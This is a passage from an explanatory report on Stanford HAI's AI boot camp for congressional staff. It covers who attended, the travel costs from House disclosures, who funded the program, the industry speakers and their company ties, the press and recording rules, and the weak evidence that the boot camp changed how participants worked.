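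Most of the House offices at each edition were outside the Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Task Force, whose membership is a rough measure of who was leading on AI in the House. The task force had 24 members, with Representative Jay Obernolte as chairman and Lieu as co-chair, and worked on its recommendations during 2024. Two members, Laurel Lee and Anna Eshoo, had staff on the final boot camp list that year. Another member, Rich McCormick, had someone from his office attend in 2025, and the 2026 booklet includes aides to Obernolte, Lieu and Sara Jacobs.

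The final list for the 2024 cohort included staff of both parties' leaders in the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries. Johnson's staffer was one of the four late additions, while Jeffries's national security adviser had been on the list from the start. Jeffries's office sent a different staffer in 2025.

In 2026, some participants already knew a great deal about AI legislation. Obernolte's aide had helped with the task force's hearings and final report and was working on bills for a national AI framework, including the question of whether federal law should override state laws. An aide to Senator Mark Kelly had helped with the release of Kelly's plan for sharing the benefits of AI. Senator Mike Rounds's AI adviser also attended, although the offices behind Schumer's framework, including Rounds's, had not taken part three years earlier. A policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley was especially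 interested in AI alignment and control, which concern whether AI systems do what people intend and whether people can stop them if they do not.

For others, AI was at most a small part of the job. Only 11 of the 24 biographies in the Stanford HAI booklet mention AI as part of the person's current work, although several of the other 13 people covered technology or telecommunications. Rulli's office sent a health policy aide and Senator Adam Schiff's office sent an adviser on energy and the environment, so the sessions on health care and on electricity for AI would have been directly relevant to them. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell are the leading Republican and Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, but they sent a national security adviser and a legislative director from their personal offices.

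This mixture made the program harder to design. Obernolte's aide hardly needed an explanation of neural networks, but a health or energy adviser might have needed one, and HAI dropped the introductory survey in 2026.

A few participants were more concerned with how Congress itself uses AI. The staffer from Jeffries's office wrote on the 2025 travel form, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, that the job involved helping members' offices find the best way to use AI in their daily work. The 2026 participant from the Senate Appropriations Committee had set up its first team for data analysis and digital innovation. One 2024 participant came from the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the running of the House.

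Stanford's paperwork does not distinguish between these groups. On the House form, the sponsor must explain why it invited each person. In 2025, Stanford gave the same explanation for all its House invitees, that each "has jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence". That describes the Science Committee's staff well, but it is a poor description of someone who helps other offices use AI tools.

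## How did Stanford report the boot camp, and who paid and spoke for industry?

HAI seems to have reported results for only the first of the four editions since ChatGPT's release, in an August 2023 news article. For the later ones, it mainly published programs, speaker lists and recordings of selected sessions. The cost figures come from travel disclosures, which Stanford and the staffers have to file.

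### What Stanford published

Stanford HAI published its 2023 article eight days after the last session. It gave the number of staffers and the rise in applications, and quoted a counsel to the House Judiciary Committee who had left with "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks" and recommended the course to every congressional staffer. It also commented on past participants' later careers, but did not report what speakers said in the sessions or where staffers disagreed with them.

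Stanford HAI's 2024 event page has sections for the speakers, each day's agenda and recordings. HAI's separate list, *2024 Congressional Boot Camp Speakers* (2024), gives each speaker's position. Neither page gives an attendance figure or describes how the event went. The only related news item from that year is a one-sentence pointer to the Bloomberg Law article on university boot camps, which appeared in July, before the event.

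The page for the following year, by Stanford HAI (2025), is much the same and still has the outdated promise of a crisis simulation.

Stanford HAI introduces a promotional video on its program page with the claim that the boot camp has been "bridging the critical gap between Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill". Below the video, the page links to recordings of the 2023 keynote on democracy, the 2025 industry panel, and the 2025 keynote.

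The 2026 booklet is the most detailed of these publications, with biographies of the speakers and all 24 expected staffers. HAI also produced a booklet in 2022 and linked to it from that year's event page. HAI prints the booklets in advance, so they show who was expected to attend and speak. No article reporting attendance or results appears to have followed the 2024, 2025 or 2026 boot camps. HAI may have felt less need for publicity once it was turning away most applicants.

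Outside coverage was also heaviest in 2023. The Washington Post, VentureBeat and the Washington Examiner all wrote about the boot camp that August, and Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) presented it as a head start on the forums Chuck Schumer was planning for senators that fall. Bloomberg Law and LegiStorm ran shorter pieces in 2024. The last two editions seem to have had little or no coverage, even though HAI had announced much better-known executives for them.

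### What the press and recording rules kept private

In its notes for participants, attached to the 2023 syllabus and repeated almost word for word in 2024, HAI barred journalists from the daytime panels and said nobody would record the discussions. It made an exception for the industry panel and the keynote dinner, where some media might be present. Only those two sessions were outside the Chatham House Rule. The 2025 recordings are of the same two sessions, so HAI probably kept a similar policy that year.

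Such rules let a staffer ask a basic question, or try out an argument that their boss rejects in public, without reading about it later. They also meant that outsiders could hear only a small part of the program. In both 2023 and 2025, the two open sessions took up two and a half hours of the three days.

The rules also give outsiders an unrepresentative picture of the boot camp. The 2025 recordings mostly show sessions with speakers from Google, OpenAI and investment firms, and leave out the professors who did most of the teaching. The boot camp may therefore look more commercial than it was, and Stanford can't use the closed sessions to correct that impression.

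*Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*, a rewritten version of the Washington Post's report, says that journalists had to keep the congressional aides anonymous even at the open sessions in 2023. The article includes one of the few exchanges between a staffer and a speaker that the press has reported. A legislative director for a House Republican, worried about AI and misinformation, asked the industry panel what companies should do before the 2024 election. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested that the FBI or intelligence agencies could brief companies on election manipulation so that they would know what to look for.

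### What a place cost

Stanford has to report what it spent on each House traveler. The table shows one form from 2024 and two from 2025, all published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Expense | 2024, one traveler | 2025, each of eight travelers | 2025, another traveler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip economy airfare | $515.99 | $527.62 | $510.00 |
| Hotel, three nights | $735.00 | $576.00 | $576.00 |
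| Meals | $249.00 | $322.00 | $322.00 |
| Ground transportation | $117.90 | $99.40 | $71.40 |
| **Total** | **$1,617.89** | **$1,525.02** | **$1,479.40** |

The 2024 traveler's costs, filed by Representative Pat Fallon's office, came to $1,617.89 ($515.99 + $735 + $249 + $117.90). HAI's estimate before the trip was higher, at $2,194, mainly because it allowed $1,000 for the flight. The cost fell in 2025 because HAI moved the group from a hotel at $245 a night to one at $192, which saved $159 per person, more than the increase in the meal allowance.

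The meal figures are probably not sums of actual bills, so the true cost of feeding a staffer may have been higher or lower. Stanford must certify on the form that it paid actual costs and not a daily allowance. Yet the 2024 amount in the filing published by the U.S. House of Representatives equals exactly two days at $69 plus two travel days at $55.50. One of those travel days was the Thursday, when the shuttle left for the airport at 5:45 a.m. and HAI had no meals planned.

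If all 27 people whom LegiStorm counted in 2024 cost about the same, Stanford spent roughly $44,000 on their travel, lodging and meals. That figure leaves out the meeting rooms, the time of dozens of speakers and the HAI staff who organized the event. HAI does not appear to have published a budget for the boot camp, so its full cost is unknown.

### Who funded it

On its 2025 sponsor form, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Stanford ticked a box declaring that it had not accepted money from any other source to finance any part of the trip, directly or indirectly. Stanford also called itself the sole sponsor in 2024.

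The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy focused on AI and data, paid most of the boot camp's cost in 2023, according to two summaries of the Washington Post's report. One of them, Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, cites Wald as saying that HAI's policy division does not take corporate funding.

The 2025 declaration does not contradict the 2023 report, because a foundation can pay for an event one year and not another. The 2023 paperwork is more puzzling, because the House Committee on Ethics named only Stanford as the sponsor in its approval letter to a participant, which the U.S. House of Representatives published. House rules would have required Stanford to identify the foundation if it had given money for the trip. The foundation may have made a general grant for HAI's work with policymakers that Stanford didn't regard as money for the trip.

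Wald's statement covered only HAI's policy division. The institute's donors included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, whose startup Inflection AI had released a chatbot three months before the 2023 boot camp. A personal gift from Hoffman is not corporate funding, and there is no sign that it paid for the boot camp, but HAI as a whole depends partly on people with money in AI companies.

### Who spoke for industry

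Each edition had a one-hour panel on the role of business, and people from companies also appeared at fireside chats and dinners. The next table lists the people HAI planned to include and, separately, the evidence that they came.

| Edition | Industry panel | Company speakers at evening events | Evidence that they spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta, Anthropic, Threshold Ventures | James Manyika (Google) | Press reports confirm Google, Meta and Anthropic |
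| 2024 | Salesforce, Credo AI, Conviction; also Michael Kratsios and DJ Patil | Manyika, in the draft program | A photograph confirms the panel, but not Manyika |
| 2025 | Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Conviction, Credo AI | Sarah Friar (OpenAI) | HAI lists recordings of both sessions; a photograph confirms Friar |
| 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz, Conviction; also Andy Song | Jensen Huang (Nvidia); John Hennessy (Alphabet) | None beyond the booklet printed in advance |

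Threshold Ventures, Conviction and Andreessen Horowitz are venture capital firms, which invest in startups. Credo AI sells software that helps organizations manage the risks of their AI systems.

The draft program for 2024 listed two names for the panel and left a space blank. A photograph in Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet shows the full panel of five, including Patil, a former US chief data scientist, and Kratsios, who was at the time an executive at the data company Scale AI. Kratsios became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, so the staffers had met someone who would soon help run the administration's AI policy.

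HAI does not appear to have published anything since the 2026 event confirming that Nvidia chief executive Huang or the panel members spoke. They probably did, since the booklet went to print shortly before the event, but speakers at that level sometimes cancel.

The kinds of speakers from industry changed over the four years. In 2023, Meta sent its chief ethicist, and Clark came from a company that presents itself as focused on safety. The Salesforce speaker in 2024 oversaw the ethical use of the company's technology. By 2025, the panel included the heads of AI policy at Google and Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at the keynote dinner. At least two of the three panelists announced for 2026 came from venture capital. The change fits the dinners' shift toward competition and industrial policy, but with three to five panelists a year, it may partly reflect who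 was available.

Huang was the clearest case of a speaker with a commercial interest in the subject. The dinner was about American-built AI technology, and Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. Such a speaker knows the industry better than almost any professor, but staffers had to distinguish that knowledge from the company's interests themselves.

Company ties were not limited to people with company titles. According to the biographies in the 2026 booklet:

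- Fei-Fei Li is co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, an AI company.
- H.-S. Philip Wong, who was on the panel about computing power and chips, is also chief scientist of the chip manufacturer TSMC, in an advisory role.
- Sanmi Koyejo, from the session on safe and robust AI, spends part of his time at Google.
- Condoleezza Rice is on the board of the software company C3.ai.
- Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, is chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

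HAI's 2025 syllabus, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, had listed only the Stanford positions of Li, Wong and Rice. A staffer who read it could have thought the chips session was purely academic. The booklet was better because it included their ties outside Stanford, but readers had to look for them in long biographies.

### The Washington Post's criticism and Stanford's reply

Nitasha Tiku of the Post wrote that for an academic event the 2023 boot camp was "inextricably tied to industry". In the passage, reprinted in *uae taps new help to gin up good press*, she cited Li's earlier work for Google Cloud and seat on Twitter's board, the speakers from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and Hoffman's donations. Wald replied that HAI wanted to inform staffers, not tell them how to legislate.

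That reply does not fully answer the criticism, because an organizer can avoid recommending any bill and still influence what staffers think by choosing whom they hear from. But company executives had a small part of the schedule, with an hour and three-quarters in 2023, counting Manyika's fireside chat, and two and a half hours in 2025. Some professors also challenged the companies, according to *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*, which mentions sessions on technology addiction and data collection for AI.

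The absence of people harmed by AI may be the more serious problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, argued in the same report that people who want to understand AI's harms need to talk to those who suffer them. Civil society groups try to present that side, but they have much less money than the technology companies.

In its description of the boot camp, HAI promises "pioneers from civil society organizations" alongside Stanford scholars and Silicon Valley leaders. The 2023 syllabus and the final 2025 syllabus list no speaker as working at such an organization. The draft 2024 syllabus lists one speaker from a policy research institution, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2026 the governance panel included Deborah Raji, a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human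 Rights who was about to join HAI. Many of the professors study bias, privacy or other harms, so staffers did hear about these problems, but mainly from academics, while companies had their own speakers.

### Is there evidence that it works?

HAI's main evidence is the careers of people who attended. In the 2023 article, Wald said one participant from the first year had joined President Biden's cabinet, and others had taken leadership positions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. HAI did not name any of them.

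These careers show that the boot camp reached people who later had influence over AI policy, but they are weak evidence that it changed what those people did. HAI selects mid- and senior-level staffers from a large pool of applicants, and some people in such a group would become senior officials without any course. The praise from the Judiciary Committee's counsel shows that at least one person found the boot camp useful, but HAI chose the quotation and printed it in an article that invited readers to apply.

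Staffers have to disclose the meetings and events they attended, but not what they learned or whether they used it. The participant from Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries's office described the events in one sentence as panel sessions and tours.

There appears to be no published test of participants' knowledge before and after the boot camp, no follow-up survey, and no study linking it to a bill, amendment or hearing. Since far more people apply than HAI can take, it could learn more at modest expense by asking accepted and rejected applicants the same questions a year later. The comparison would be imperfect because HAI does not choose participants at random, but it would be better evidence than a list of promotions.

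An effect on legislation would be much harder to prove. Many people shape a bill, and staffers could also learn about AI elsewhere, such as in courses by Johns Hopkins and Princeton. Going by Bloomberg Law's report, the Johns Hopkins session, on a Friday in July 2024, was to teach nearly twice as many staffers as went to Stanford the next month. It was to cover AI in government, national security and ethics. Princeton's sessions in May and June 2024 also included staff from federal agencies. A staffer who attended two of these courses and also met company lobbyists would find it hard to say which of them had shaped a particular clause.
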